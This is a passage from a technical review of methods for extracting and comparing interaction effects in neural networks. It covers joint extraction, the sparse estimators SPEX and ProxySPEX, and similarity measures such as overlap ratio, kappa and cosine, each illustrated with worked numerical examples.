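The advantage of using the same set remains. This table shows the cost of the effects 1 and 0.8 for different values of α:

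| α | Same set | Different sets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 2.8 | 3.6 |

The difference is always 0.8, but it falls from 44% of the total cost when α is 0 to 22% when α is 1.

#### Common and separate parts of γ

Chen and colleagues found the complete penalty difficult to minimise, so they made a further assumption. They expect well-trained networks to divide their scores into AND and OR parts in similar ways. They therefore write each γ as the sum of a common part, which is the same for all the networks, and a part specific to one network:

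γ_T⁽ⁱ⁾ = γ̄_T + γ̂_T⁽ⁱ⁾.

The procedure limits the size of the specific part to half of the average absolute change in that network's score between the fully masked and complete inputs. If this average is 5, the procedure clips the specific part to between −2.5 and 2.5.

This limit is fairly loose. An explanation that uses only AND effects needs a γ of half the score, and one that uses only OR effects needs a γ of minus half the score. On a typical input, a network can therefore reach either extreme even if the common part is zero. But a common part still moves the networks' divisions in the same direction during the optimisation, so the method partly assumes the similarity between the networks that it is supposed to measure.

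#### The error term

The last addition deals with noise. Each score now has three parts:

v(x_T) = v_and(x_T) + v_or(x_T) + ε_T.

The optimisation also chooses the error ε_T, which doesn't contribute to any interaction and plays the same role as Zhang and colleagues' tolerance. Chen and colleagues also limit it to 2% of the change in score, but they use the change on each input rather than the average.

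Even such a small error can greatly change high-order effects. The AND effect of six variables combines 64 scores, so changing each by 0.1 in the right direction can change the effect by 6.4, compared with at most 0.4 for a pair. Because the penalty favours small effects, the error term mainly removes high-order interactions.

Li and Zhang suggest setting this limit at 5%, while Lou and colleagues use 1%. A study with a stricter limit may find more high-order interactions simply because it leaves more noise to be explained. High-order interactions are also the ones that two networks are least likely to share.

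### Does joint extraction exaggerate the overlap?

Joint extraction solves the problem of the two identical copies of model C. The row-maximum penalty is 2 if both copies have the same description, but 4 if one description uses two separate words and the other uses the pair. The procedure therefore gives both copies the same description.

Extracting interactions jointly causes problems when the networks differ. Suppose we extract them from models A and C, where A responds only when both words are present and C adds up their separate contributions.

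| Description of model C | Row-maximum penalty for models A and C | Total absolute effect in both models |
|---|---|---|
| Separate words | 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 | 4 |
| AND effect and OR effect of the pair | 2 + 1 = 3 | 4 |

Model A has an AND effect of 2 in both rows. In the second row, model C's AND effect of 1 adds no penalty, because model A has a larger effect on the same set. The total absolute effect is the same in both rows, so changing α doesn't affect the choice. Joint extraction therefore always selects the second row and assigns the two models a shared AND interaction, even though model C's scores are what we would expect from two words that don't interact.

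If we pair model C with model B instead, the same reasoning gives a shared OR interaction. So the interactions that joint extraction finds in a network can depend on the network we compare it with.

Joint extraction can't produce arbitrary overlap, because its descriptions must fit the scores of both networks. With α above zero, for example, models A and B keep their separate AND and OR effects. But when several descriptions fit, the procedure favors one in which the networks have more in common. The result therefore measures how similar the networks can look under a reasonably sparse description. They may look less similar under other descriptions that are just as sparse.

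#### The evidence for the method

Chen and colleagues compared joint and separate extraction on three pairs of networks: two BERT models, the language models LLaMA and OPT-1.3B, and the image classifiers ResNet-20 and VGG-16. In the comparisons they report, joint extraction found a larger proportion of shared interactions than separate extraction. For one sentence from a film review, joint extraction found 25 shared interactions among the 50 strongest in each BERT model, while separate extraction found 16.

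The penalty is designed to produce an increase like this, so the increase cannot show that the additional nine interactions are real. Chen and colleagues also varied α from 0 to 1 for the BERT models and found that the overlap fell as α rose, while sparsity changed little. They take this as evidence that the row-maximum penalty works. Because the networks stayed the same throughout, it also means the measured overlap depends on a setting the experimenter chooses.

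Chen and colleagues use joint extraction to find patterns that deserve trust, so their argument for it does not depend on it being a neutral measure. Because sparsity alone leaves several possible explanations, they add agreement between networks as a second criterion. The choice of γ does not affect how well the effects reproduce the scores, so joint extraction loses little accuracy, and the interactions it finds are only slightly less sparse.

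This argument is reasonable for choosing between explanations that fit equally well, but it doesn't work for finding out whether two networks are similar. If we choose the explanations because they are similar, we cannot then use their similarity as evidence that the networks have converged.

Using only AND effects avoids the problem, because they require no γ and two networks with the same scores therefore always have the same effects. Chen and colleagues used this method as a baseline for the BERT models and found that it gave less sparse explanations and less overlap than joint extraction. We don't know the correct overlap for these models, so the lower overlap doesn't show that the method is a worse measure of similarity. But AND effects are still sensitive to noise, and describing OR relationships with them takes many terms.

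### Which method did the 2026 studies use?

In their June 2026 study of language models, Lou and colleagues extracted each model's interactions separately. The procedure in their appendix takes a single network and minimises only the L1 norm, with no row-maximum penalty and no common part of γ. The penalty for using different sets therefore cannot explain the agreement they found. Their main text could suggest joint extraction, because it says that they learned the effects "following Chen et al."

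Extracting interactions separately can still underestimate agreement, because similar networks may be given different descriptions. This depends on the starting values, which Lou and colleagues do not state. If every γ started at zero for both models, the optimisation may often have resolved ties the same way. For two copies of model C, zero already minimises the L1 norm, so both would keep the same description. Random starting values could have led to different descriptions.

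Zhang and colleagues are less clear in their August 2026 study. In their methods section, they give the objective described earlier, which involves a single network. For the comparison of two language models, they say only that they followed "prior work" to extract shared interactions, and they cite Chen and colleagues' paper. That paper mainly contributes joint extraction but also describes separate extraction as a baseline, so Zhang and colleagues may have used either method.

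The same uncertainty affects their test of which interactions generalise to new data. They trained a second image classifier on held-out images and counted an interaction as generalisable if both classifiers had it. They refer to the comparison of language models for the definition of a shared interaction. If they used joint extraction here too, the row-maximum penalty may have increased the proportion of interactions that appear to generalise.

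## Estimating interactions when the input has many parts

An input with *n* variables has 2ⁿ masked states. Ten words give 1,024 states, which take ten seconds to run through a network at 100 runs a second. Twenty words give 1,048,576 states and take almost three hours, and thirty words give over a billion and take about four months. This is why the studies described so far use about ten variables. Lou and colleagues also say they left out larger models because of the computation required.

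One way to reduce the computation is to consider only small sets. A hundred words form 4,950 pairs, which an ordinary regression can handle, but about 75 million sets of five. Sparse estimators avoid listing the sets by relying on the finding that few effects are large and searching for those few with a limited number of masked states. Researchers based mainly at UC Berkeley developed the three methods described here. Lou and colleagues mention all three as ways to reduce computation but did not use them.

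### The sparse Möbius transform

Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024) assume in *Learning to Understand* that only *K* of the 2ⁿ AND effects differ from zero. The experimenter chooses a few words, masks every combination of them, and keeps all the other words. Applying the AND formula to the model's scores on these inputs gives totals that each add up the effects of many sets.

Suppose an input has six words, *a* to *f*, and only three AND effects: 2 for {*a*, *d*}, 1 for {*a*, *e*} and 4 for {*b*}. The table shows the non-zero totals for two choices of which words to vary.

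| Words varied | Sets included in the total | Effects among them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* and *b* | those with *a* but not *b* | {*a*, *d*}, {*a*, *e*} | 3 |
| *a* and *b* | those with *b* but not *a* | {*b*} | 4 |
| *c* and *d* | those with *d* but not *c* | {*a*, *d*} | 2 |
| *c* and *d* | those with neither *c* nor *d* | {*a*, *e*}, {*b*} | 5 |

The experimenter sees only the totals. To find which sets produced them, they repeat the calculation with one more word masked throughout. Masking *a* or *d* reduces the total of 2 to zero, and masking any other word leaves it unchanged, so that total must come from {*a*, *d*} alone. Masking *d* reduces the total of 3 to 1, so that total contains more than one effect. Subtracting the 2 that {*a*, *d*} contributes leaves 1, which the same test traces to {*a*, *e*}.

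For six words, this takes up to 56 runs, hardly fewer than the full 64. It saves more runs on longer inputs, because the number grows in proportion to *Kn* instead of 2ⁿ. If no interaction has more than *t* words, the number grows only as *Kt* log *n*, because the experimenter can mask several words at once to locate the relevant ones. This comes from group testing, in which a laboratory pools blood samples so that one negative result clears many people.

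These results hold for very long inputs and leave out constant factors. They also assume that the *K* sets are chosen at random, whereas Kang and colleagues expect words in a strong pair to also appear together in strong triples. On synthetic functions with 1,000 variables and 100 effects, the method recovered every effect from roughly 100,000 masked states. The real models they tested had only about 20 input variables, and describing their scores almost perfectly took a few thousand of the roughly one million AND effects.

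Real scores also contain small irregularities, which the AND formula amplifies for large sets. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the sparse Möbius transform fails in practice for this reason.

### SPEX

SPEX, short for Spectral Explainer, searches for Fourier coefficients instead of AND effects. A Fourier coefficient is an average of the scores over all 2ⁿ masked states, with some scores counted negatively. If the scores have independent errors of variance σ², a coefficient computed from every state has error variance σ²/2ⁿ, compared with 2ᵏσ² for an AND effect of *k* words. An estimate from fewer states is less precise, but it still averages the errors instead of adding them.

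The procedure resembles the previous one:

1. Draw eight random masking patterns and combine them in all 256 possible ways. Do this three times with new patterns.
2. Repeat each group of 256 masks several times, each time switching a chosen set of words from masked to present or the reverse.
3. Calculate a Fourier transform for each group. Each resulting number is a total of many coefficients, but often only one of them is large.
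4. Identify the large coefficient from its changes of sign. Switching words reverses the sign of a coefficient if its set contains an odd number of them.
5. Subtract the coefficients found so far and search again.

Kang and colleagues use a BCH code, an error-correcting code from digital communications, to choose which words to switch. The code lets them identify a set even if noise has reversed some signs. With their settings, the basic decoder is sure to succeed if the number of words in the set plus the number of wrong signs is at most five, so it tolerates three wrong signs for a pair but none for a set of five. They add a second decoder that tries several likely sign patterns, but larger sets remain harder to find. If SPEX misses different large sets in each of two networks, the networks will seem to agree mainly on small interactions.

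In the main experiments, SPEX used 31,488 runs per input for about 100 to 200 variables and 43,008 for about 1,000 to 2,000. With fewer than 15 variables, masking every subset takes fewer runs than SPEX.

Kang and colleagues tested how well the recovered coefficients predicted the scores of 10,000 random masked states. They compared SPEX with LIME, which gives each variable a separate effect and ignores interactions. The tasks were classifying film reviews and answering questions from the HotpotQA and DROP datasets.

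| Task | Length of input | R² with SPEX | R² with LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Film reviews | 128–255 words | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.46 |

For the longest reviews, SPEX raises R² by 0.12 over separate word effects and leaves 0.29 of the variation unexplained. A comparison of two networks on such inputs would capture little of that remainder, which could contain more interactions than SPEX found.

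HotpotQA labels the sentences that people need to answer each question, and SPEX recovered more of these sentences than two competing methods did. The labels don't show how the sentences combine, a gap that *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) also points out. That paper describes SPEX as easy to transfer to other models because it needs only their outputs, but notes that researchers have tested it on only a handful of datasets.

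### ProxySPEX

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) runs the network on randomly masked inputs, then trains gradient-boosted trees to predict its scores. These are a series of small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones, and they need less compute than the network. Their Fourier coefficients can be calculated exactly, without running the network again. The method keeps the largest coefficients and sometimes re-estimates them by regression. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the full set.

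Trees work well here if interactions are hierarchical, meaning that a strong interaction comes with strong interactions among its subsets. Butler and colleagues used SPEX to check for this hierarchy in film reviews and captioned images. They took the set of variables for each of the strongest coefficients, removed one variable at a time, and checked whether the smaller set also had one of the strongest coefficients. On average, more than 80% did.

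Part of this hierarchy follows from using Fourier coefficients. Model D from the section on definitions has only one AND effect, among three words, yet the coefficients for all subsets of those words are equally large. A high rate therefore doesn't show that a network also uses the smaller combinations as separate AND interactions. When Butler and colleagues built functions from random sets of five variables with no effects for their subsets, the trees performed poorly.

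The number of runs is *α* · *n* · log₂ *n*, with *α* between 2 and 8. For 100 variables, this gives about 1,300 to 5,300 runs. Butler and colleagues report that ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many runs as SPEX for the same accuracy, and that it predicts about 15% to 25% more accurately than a regression with separate effects. The speedup was smaller, about threefold for a small language model and fivefold for a model that matches images with captions.

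A fifty-word prompt would take about 2,260 runs at the highest setting, only twice as many as Lou and colleagues used for ten words. The number of runs is therefore no longer a good reason to restrict a comparison to ten words. It is harder to tell estimation errors apart from differences between the networks.

### What a comparison of two networks would need

#### The same masks and the same target

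If we apply ProxySPEX to two copies of one network but draw new random masks for each, the trees will learn from different examples and the two lists of interactions will differ. Using the same masks and random settings for both copies gives identical lists. This is easy to arrange because SPEX and ProxySPEX both choose their masks before running the network.

We can also use shared masks to compare the networks more directly, by subtracting one network's score from the other's on every mask and estimating the Fourier coefficients of the difference. Because the Fourier transform is linear, each of these coefficients equals the difference between the two networks' coefficients. If the networks differ in only a few interactions, the score difference has few large coefficients, even if each network has many.

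Using the same masks for both networks can produce the same error in each, which would make them look as if they rely on the same interactions. Repeating the comparison with a second set of masks would show which shared interactions depend on the first set.

For question answering, both methods score how likely a network is to produce the answer it gave to the complete prompt. Two networks may give different answers, so a comparison has to score the same answer for both. It should also use the log-probability of the whole answer rather than perplexity, the usual measure, because perplexity averages over tokens and the networks may split the same answer into different numbers of tokens.

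#### A common basis

Comparing Fourier coefficients directly is the simplest choice, because the scores determine them uniquely. Butler and colleagues also give formulas that convert them into AND effects or OR effects. In the +1 and −1 coding introduced earlier, the AND effect of a set *S* is

I_and(S) = 2^|S| · Σ (−1)^(|T| − |S|) · F(T), summed over every set T that contains S,

where F(T) is the Fourier coefficient of *T*. In model D, every coefficient is 1/4. The AND effect of a pair is 4 · (1/4 − 1/4) = 0, and that of all three words is 8 · 1/4 = 2, as it should be.

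If an estimator misses the three-word coefficient, the pair's effect becomes 4 · 1/4 = 1. Model D then appears to have an AND effect of 1 for every pair, as model E does, although the two models share no AND interactions. One missed coefficient can therefore make two models look more similar than they are, as well as more different. The factor 2^|S| also multiplies any error in the coefficients by 32 for a set of five.

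Random masks make this worse for long inputs. Almost every random mask of a 1,000-word review hides between 45% and 55% of the words, and the R² values above come from such masks. The AND effect of a pair depends on states in which at most two words remain, which the estimators have practically no data on. The Fourier coefficients may therefore describe half-masked reviews well and still give unreliable AND effects.

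The conversion formulas also treat the score either entirely as AND effects or entirely as OR effects. Lou and colleagues use a mixture of the two, so results from SPEX or ProxySPEX would not be directly comparable with theirs.

#### Error bars for each effect

An interaction can be missing from a network's list because the network doesn't use it or because the estimator missed it. Suppose an interaction has an effect of 0.30 in both networks, each estimate has a standard error of 0.10, and we count only estimates above 0.25. Each estimate exceeds the threshold 69% of the time. If the errors are independent, we find the interaction in exactly one network 43% of the time and wrongly record a difference.

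Kang et al. and Butler et al. measure accuracy by R², which describes the prediction as a whole and doesn't give the error in any single effect. For ProxySPEX, we could estimate these errors without running the network again, by refitting the trees many times to random samples of the masks already run. SPEX depends on complete groups of masks, so we would have to run the network on new groups.

We should count an interaction as different between the two networks only if the error bar for the difference between its two effects excludes zero. An interaction found in one network but too uncertain in the other should be labeled "undecided". Otherwise, a less accurate estimate for one network would lower the measured agreement.

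The same computing budget can reconstruct some scores more accurately than others. *Spectral Feedback for Test-Time Alignment of Protein Diffusion Models* (2026) applies SPEX to two ways of scoring the outputs of one protein model. At equal budgets, R² tended to be higher for one score than for the other, possibly because the other varied more. If the scores of newer language models are easier to reconstruct, those models could appear to share more interactions for that reason alone.

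### Comparisons so far

Kang and colleagues come closest to such a comparison in a case study of one prompt. The prompt describes a runaway trolley heading away from five people and asks whether it is true that you should not pull the lever. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time, and Meta's smaller Llama 3.2 3B was right only 11.8% of the time.

SPEX found different interactions behind these similar error rates. In GPT-4o mini, the two occurrences of "trolley" together with "pulling" and "lever" pushed the model towards the wrong answer. In Llama, one strong interaction was among the words "you haven't yet", from a final sentence about not having stretched. Removing that sentence raised Llama's accuracy to 20.8%, which supports the finding that the sentence misled the model. But Kang and colleagues did not calculate an overlap score or error bars, so some of the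 other differences may come from estimation error.

No known study uses a sparse estimator to measure how many interactions two models share. A first test could use the ten-word prompts from existing studies. ProxySPEX would need at most about 270 of the 1,024 masked states for each prompt, and running both models on all 1,024 would give their exact Fourier coefficients. Comparing the estimated overlap with the exact overlap would show how much error the estimator adds, at least for short inputs.

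## Turning two lists of interactions into a similarity score

Extraction gives each network a list of interactions with their effects. Researchers compare these lists in several ways, which can give very different results. The table shows invented effects for two networks, A and B (not the models A and B from the film review), on an input of three words, *a*, *b* and *c*. All the effects are AND effects, and both networks score 0 when every word is masked.

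| Interaction | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| {*a*} | +2.0 | +1.8 |
| {*b*} | +1.0 | −0.2 |
| {*c*} | – | +0.9 |
| {*a*, *b*} | +0.5 | +0.6 |
| {*a*, *c*} | – | −0.8 |
| {*b*, *c*} | −1.5 | – |
| {*a*, *b*, *c*} | +1.4 | – |

On the complete input, network A scores 3.4 and network B scores 2.3. The similarity of their lists ranges from 0.27 to 0.96, depending on the measure.

### Counting shared interactions

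The *overlap ratio* is the number of shared interactions divided by the number of salient interactions in one of the networks. Chen and colleagues count an interaction as shared if it is salient in both networks, whatever its sign. Networks A and B share three interactions out of five, {*a*}, {*b*} and {*a*, *b*}, so the overlap ratio is 3/5. Chen and colleagues calculate separate ratios for AND and OR interactions. If they compare more than two networks, a shared interaction has to be salient in all of them, so adding a network cannot increase the number of shared interactions.

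The ratio gives every interaction the same weight, so agreement on {*a*}, the strongest effect in both networks, counts no more than agreement on {*a*, *b*}.

It also counts {*b*} as shared, although this word raises the score in network A and lowers it in network B. Lou and colleagues require the two effects to have the same sign, which leaves {*a*} and {*a*, *b*} and reduces the ratio to 2/5. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had already used this test to see which of a network's interactions carry over to a reference network trained on the test data. They require the effect to be salient in both networks and to have the same sign in each.

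Sign matching tests whether two networks use a combination in the same way, while ignoring signs tests only whether both respond to it. But sign matching makes the ratio more sensitive to errors in weak effects. Network B's effect for {*b*} is only −0.2, so an error of 0.3 could flip its sign and turn a disagreement into an agreement.

### Choosing which effects count as salient

We can select each network's salient effects with a threshold or by taking the *k* strongest. Chen and colleagues use a threshold of 5% of a network's largest effect to show that its interactions are sparse, but they calculate the overlap ratio from the *k* strongest, for different values of *k*.

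The choice of *k* can change the result considerably. These are the overlap ratios for networks A and B, ignoring signs:

| *k* | Shared interactions | Overlap ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {*a*} | 1 |
| 2 | {*a*} | 1/2 |
| 3 | {*a*} | 1/3 |
| 4 | {*a*} | 1/4 |
| 5 | {*a*}, {*b*}, {*a*, *b*} | 3/5 |

Selecting the *k* strongest effects from each network gives both lists the same length, so the ratio is the same for both networks. But the lists can then include many effects close to zero, as they probably did in the repeated BERT extractions.

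A threshold avoids this problem, but the result depends on how we set it. If the threshold is 5% of the largest effect, a single strong effect can remove others from the list. For example, if network A's effect for {*a*} were 20 instead of 2, the threshold would be 1.0. Neither {*b*} nor {*a*, *b*} would exceed it, although their effects had not changed.

Other studies base the threshold on the average change in score between the fully masked input and the complete one. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* sets it at 3% of this change, and Zhang and colleagues set it at 2%. Lou and colleagues also select effects by size but don't give their threshold.

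The two networks may also need different thresholds. If all of network B's effects were a tenth as large, a threshold of 0.1 for both networks would leave only {*a*} on network B's list, even though the relative sizes of its effects had stayed the same. Setting each network's threshold in proportion to its own effects or scores would keep the original list.

### Comparing strength instead of numbers

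Chen et al., Lou et al. and Zhang et al. all sum positive and negative effects separately at each order. The table gives the fraction of each total that comes from shared interactions, using the sign-matched definition.

| Order and sign | Network A: shared / all | Network B: shared / all |
|---|---|---|
| 1, positive | 2.0 / 3.0 | 1.8 / 2.7 |
| 1, negative | – | 0 / 0.2 |
| 2, positive | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.6 / 0.6 |
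| 2, negative | 0 / 1.5 | 0 / 0.8 |
| 3, positive | 0 / 1.4 | – |

Grouping interactions by order shows whether two networks agree mainly on single words or also on larger combinations. Separating the signs keeps positive and negative effects from cancelling and making an order look inactive. But a percentage can depend on very few interactions. At order 2, for example, both networks share 100% of their positive strength, but in each network that strength comes from a single pair of words. Zhang and colleagues draw no strong conclusions about orders 8 to 10 because they contain so few interactions.

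A network's *strength ratio* is the sum of the absolute effects of its shared interactions, across all orders, divided by the same sum for all its salient interactions. It is (2.0 + 0.5)/6.4 = 0.39 for network A and (1.8 + 0.6)/4.3 = 0.56 for network B.

The strength ratio is high if the networks share their strongest interactions, even if they differ in many weak ones. The sign rule matters more for network A, where {*b*} has an effect of 1.0, than for network B, where its effect is −0.2. If we ignored signs, the ratios would be 0.55 and 0.60.

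### How far the effects cancel

Some effects raise a network's score and others lower it. Lou and colleagues measure how much of their total strength remains after positive and negative effects cancel. They call this the *uncancelled effect ratio*, or ρ (rho):

ρ = |Σ I(S)| / Σ |I(S)|,

where both sums run over the same set of interactions. It is 1 if all the effects have the same sign and 0 if they cancel completely.

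| Interactions included | ρ for network A | ρ for network B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.4/6.4 = 0.53 | 2.3/4.3 = 0.53 |
| Shared | 2.5/2.5 = 1 | 2.4/2.4 = 1 |
| Non-shared | 0.9/3.9 = 0.23 | 0.1/1.9 = 0.05 |

The value of ρ for all interactions describes a single network and doesn't measure its similarity to another, so Lou and colleagues calculate ρ separately for shared and non-shared interactions.

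The extraction method affects ρ. When ρ is computed over all the effects, its numerator is the change in score from the fully masked input to the complete input, apart from small errors. The extraction minimises the denominator, so it selects a description with as little overall cancellation as possible.

Zhang and colleagues' coefficient η also measures cancellation, but only among interactions of the same order and type. Effects can cancel between orders and types as well, so ρ can't be higher than η for the same list. For network A, η is 0.84 and ρ is 0.53.

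### Kappa

Lou and colleagues' main measure of similarity, κ (kappa), compares the net effects of shared and non-shared interactions. For one of the two networks, let v_shared be the sum of its shared effects on the complete input, and v_non the sum of its other salient effects. Then

κ = |v_shared| / (|v_shared| + |v_non|),

averaged over all inputs. Lou and colleagues calculate κ for each network and report the average of the two values.

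In network A, the shared effects add up to 2.5 and the others to 1.0 − 1.5 + 1.4 = 0.9, so κ is 2.5/3.4 = 0.74. In network B, the shared effects add up to 2.4 and the others to −0.2 + 0.9 − 0.8 = −0.1, so κ is 2.4/2.5 = 0.96. The average is 0.85.

The strength ratios are only 0.39 and 0.56. For one network and one input, we can write κ in terms of the strength ratio *s* and the two values of ρ:

κ = s·ρ_shared / (s·ρ_shared + (1 − s)·ρ_non).

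κ equals the strength ratio if shared and non-shared effects cancel to the same degree, and exceeds it if the non-shared effects cancel more. Lou and colleagues report both that non-shared effects cancel more and that κ is high for advanced models. These findings are not independent, because the extra cancellation raises κ.

#### Stronger disagreement can raise kappa

Suppose we change network A's effects for {*b*, *c*} and {*a*, *b*, *c*}, which network B doesn't have, and leave everything else the same.

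| Effect of {*b*, *c*} | Effect of {*a*, *b*, *c*} | Net non-shared effect | Strength ratio for A | κ for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | +1.4 | 0.9 | 0.39 | 0.74 |
| −2.4 | +1.4 | 0 | 0.34 | 1 |
| −11.5 | +10.5 | 0 | 0.10 | 1 |

In the last row, 90% of the strength in network A belongs to interactions that network B does not share, but κ is at its maximum. On a longer input, we could add hundreds more non-shared interactions in pairs of +1 and −1 without changing κ.

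κ can also be much lower than the strength ratio. Suppose two networks share effects of +3.0 and −2.9, and each has one other effect of 0.1. The strength ratio is 5.9/6.0 = 0.98, but κ is only 0.5 because the shared effects almost cancel.

#### What kappa is a share of

κ is only approximately the fraction of a model's prediction score that comes from shared interactions, which is how Lou and colleagues describe it. First, κ leaves out the score the model gives the target token when all ten selected words are masked. Second, the shared and non-shared effects can have opposite signs. Network B's shared effects add up to 2.4, which is more than its score of 2.3, so they make up 104% of the score rather than the 96% given by κ.

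The average over inputs gives each prompt the same weight. A prompt with net effects of 0.025 and 0.009 contributes the same κ as one with net effects of 2.5 and 0.9, although the selected words hardly change the first prompt's score.

### Should cancelling effects count?

Lou and colleagues measure the net effect because effects that cancel barely change the prediction on the complete input, and because they think such effects are likely to be noise.

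The first reason is sound if we only want to know why a network gives a particular answer to a particular prompt. The network actually receives the complete prompt, whereas masked inputs are artificial.

But effects that cancel each other out can change the prediction considerably when some words are missing. The table shows what network B's shared and non-shared interactions contribute to its score.

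| Words left in place | Shared effects | Non-shared effects | Score of network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b* and *c* | 2.4 | −0.1 | 2.3 |
| *a* and *c* | 1.8 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| *b* and *c* | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| *c* only | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If we mask *a*, no shared interaction remains active in either network. Network B then scores 0.7, while network A scores 1.0 − 1.5 = −0.5. If these are log-odds, network B gives the target token a probability of 67% and network A gives it 38%. We wouldn't expect such a difference from an average κ of 0.85 on the complete input.

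This objection applies especially to Lou and colleagues, who justify treating interactions as inference patterns by showing that the interactions reproduce the scores on all 1,024 masked states. They use only one of these states to compute κ. We could instead add up |v_shared| and |v_non| over all masked states before dividing, which gives 0.73 for network A and 0.79 for network B. Changing network A's effect for {*b*, *c*} from −1.5 to −2.4, which raised its κ to 1, leaves this ratio at 0.73.

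#### Are cancelling effects noise?

Noise should cancel when the AND effects are added, because their sum depends only on the scores of the unmasked and fully masked inputs. With ten words, errors in the scores of the 1,022 partly masked inputs can produce large AND effects, but these add up to zero.

However, effects can cancel without being noise. Suppose a network outputs 2 whenever at least two of three words are present, and 0 otherwise. This simple rule has AND effects of +2 for each pair and −4 for all three words, so ρ is 2/10 = 0.2. No mixture of AND and OR effects has a smaller total absolute effect, so sparse extraction can't remove the cancellation.

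Lou and colleagues cite earlier work for the claim that cancelling interactions often arise when a network overfits, meaning that it learns details of its training data that don't apply to new data. One of these studies, *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, tracks the total absolute effect at each order during training and finds that larger interactions grow as a network begins to overfit. But a total of absolute effects is the same whether or not the effects cancel, so this result doesn't show that cancelling effects are noise. A more direct test would check whether cancelling effects also appear in a reference network trained on other data.

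### Why the two networks get different values

The strength ratio and κ usually differ between the two networks because each calculation uses only one network's effects. The overlap ratio also differs if one list is longer. For example, if we raise the threshold to 0.25 for both networks, {*b*} drops off network B's list, and the overlap ratio is then 2/5 for network A and 2/4 for network B.

It is better to report both overlap ratios than only their average, because the difference between them can be informative. Suppose a small network has a single interaction and a large one has the same interaction and 20 others. The overlap ratio is 1 for the small network and 1/21 for the large one, which shows that the large network uses everything the small one does and much more. The average is 0.52, which could also come from two networks that each share about half of their interactions.

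Another measure is symmetric from the start. *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) uses the *intersection over union* (IoU), which is the number of interactions salient in both networks divided by the number salient in at least one. Networks A and B share three of the seven different sets in their lists, so their IoU is 3/7, or 0.43. Cheng and colleagues calculate the IoU separately for each order, which for A and B gives 2/3 for single words, 1/3 for pairs and 0 for the set of three. They ignore signs, as Chen and colleagues do.

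### Taking differences in strength into account

None of these measures compares a shared interaction's strength in the two networks. Suppose network B's effect for {*a*} were 0.1 instead of 1.8. The strongest interaction in network A would then be the weakest in network B, but it would still count as shared. Network A's overlap ratio, strength ratio and κ would not change, because they don't use the size of network B's effects. The average κ would fall only from 0.85 to 0.81.

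#### Using the smaller effect

*Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* also contains a measure that takes strength into account, used there to compare a layer of a network with the final layer. The shared effect of an interaction is the smaller of its two effects in absolute value if they have the same sign, and zero otherwise. For networks A and B, the shared effect is 1.8 for {*a*} and 0.5 for {*a*, *b*}. The sum, 2.3, is 36% of the total strength in network A and 53% in network B.

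The paper first divides each layer's effects by that layer's average change in score, so that larger scores alone don't make a layer's interactions look stronger. If we divide network A's effects by its score on this input, 3.4, and network B's by its score, 2.3, both percentages become 39%.

A *weighted Jaccard similarity* combines the two lists into a single value. *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts* (2023) uses a Jaccard similarity to compare the interactions that one network uses on training and test data. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions*, define it as follows:

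1. Give each interaction two entries, one for a positive effect and one for a negative effect. The entry that doesn't apply is zero.
2. Add up the smaller value of each entry across the two lists.
3. Add up the larger value of each entry.
4. Divide the first total by the second.

For networks A and B, this gives 2.3/8.4 = 0.27. Because {*b*} has two entries, its opposite effects do not count as agreement. If network B's effect for {*a*} fell to 0.1, the similarity would fall to 0.07.

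#### Cosine similarity

We can also treat each list as a vector, with one entry for every possible interaction and zeros for those that are missing. The *cosine* of two vectors is

cos(A, B) = Σ I_A(S)·I_B(S) / (√Σ I_A(S)² · √Σ I_B(S)²).

The similarity score is 1 if all the effects have the same proportions in both networks, 0 if they have no overall relationship, and −1 if the proportions are the same but all the signs are reversed.

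For networks A and B, only {*a*}, {*b*} and {*a*, *b*} contribute to the numerator, which is 3.6 − 0.2 + 0.3 = 3.7. The vectors have lengths of 3.08 and 2.26, so the cosine is 3.7/6.94 = 0.53. If network B's effect for {*a*} were 0.1, the cosine would fall to 0.07.

The cosine has several advantages over the ratios. It gives a single value for both networks and doesn't require a threshold. It subtracts opposite effects instead of excluding them, and a weak disagreement such as the one over {*b*} makes little difference. Non-shared effects lower it even if they cancel, because squaring removes their signs. Multiplying all of one network's effects by the same positive number doesn't change it, so it can be used to compare networks with different ranges of scores.

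However, squaring gives strong effects a lot of weight. The single word *a* contributes 3.6 of the 3.7 in the numerator, so the cosine largely reflects the networks' agreement on one word. Calculating a separate cosine for each order would show this.

A full vector also includes every small error. Suppose each score has an independent error with a typical size of 0.05. With ten words, the vector of errors in all the AND effects has a typical length of about 12, four times the length of network A's vector, because the error variance of an effect doubles with each word it includes. Two networks with the same real effects as network A but independent errors would have a cosine of only about 0.06. A cosine between AND effects therefore still needs an error term in the extraction or a threshold. If we include OR effects, the cosine also depends on how the extraction divides each score between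 AND and OR effects.

Fourier coefficients avoid both problems because they are unique and less sensitive to errors. If we leave out the constant coefficient, the cosine between two networks' Fourier coefficients equals the correlation between their scores across all masked states. For networks A and B, this cosine is 0.81. The cosine between their AND effects is lower, at 0.53, because {*a*} affects half of the eight masked states, while {*a*, *b*, *c*}, on which the networks differ, affects only one.

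## What has been found across architectures, sizes and training data

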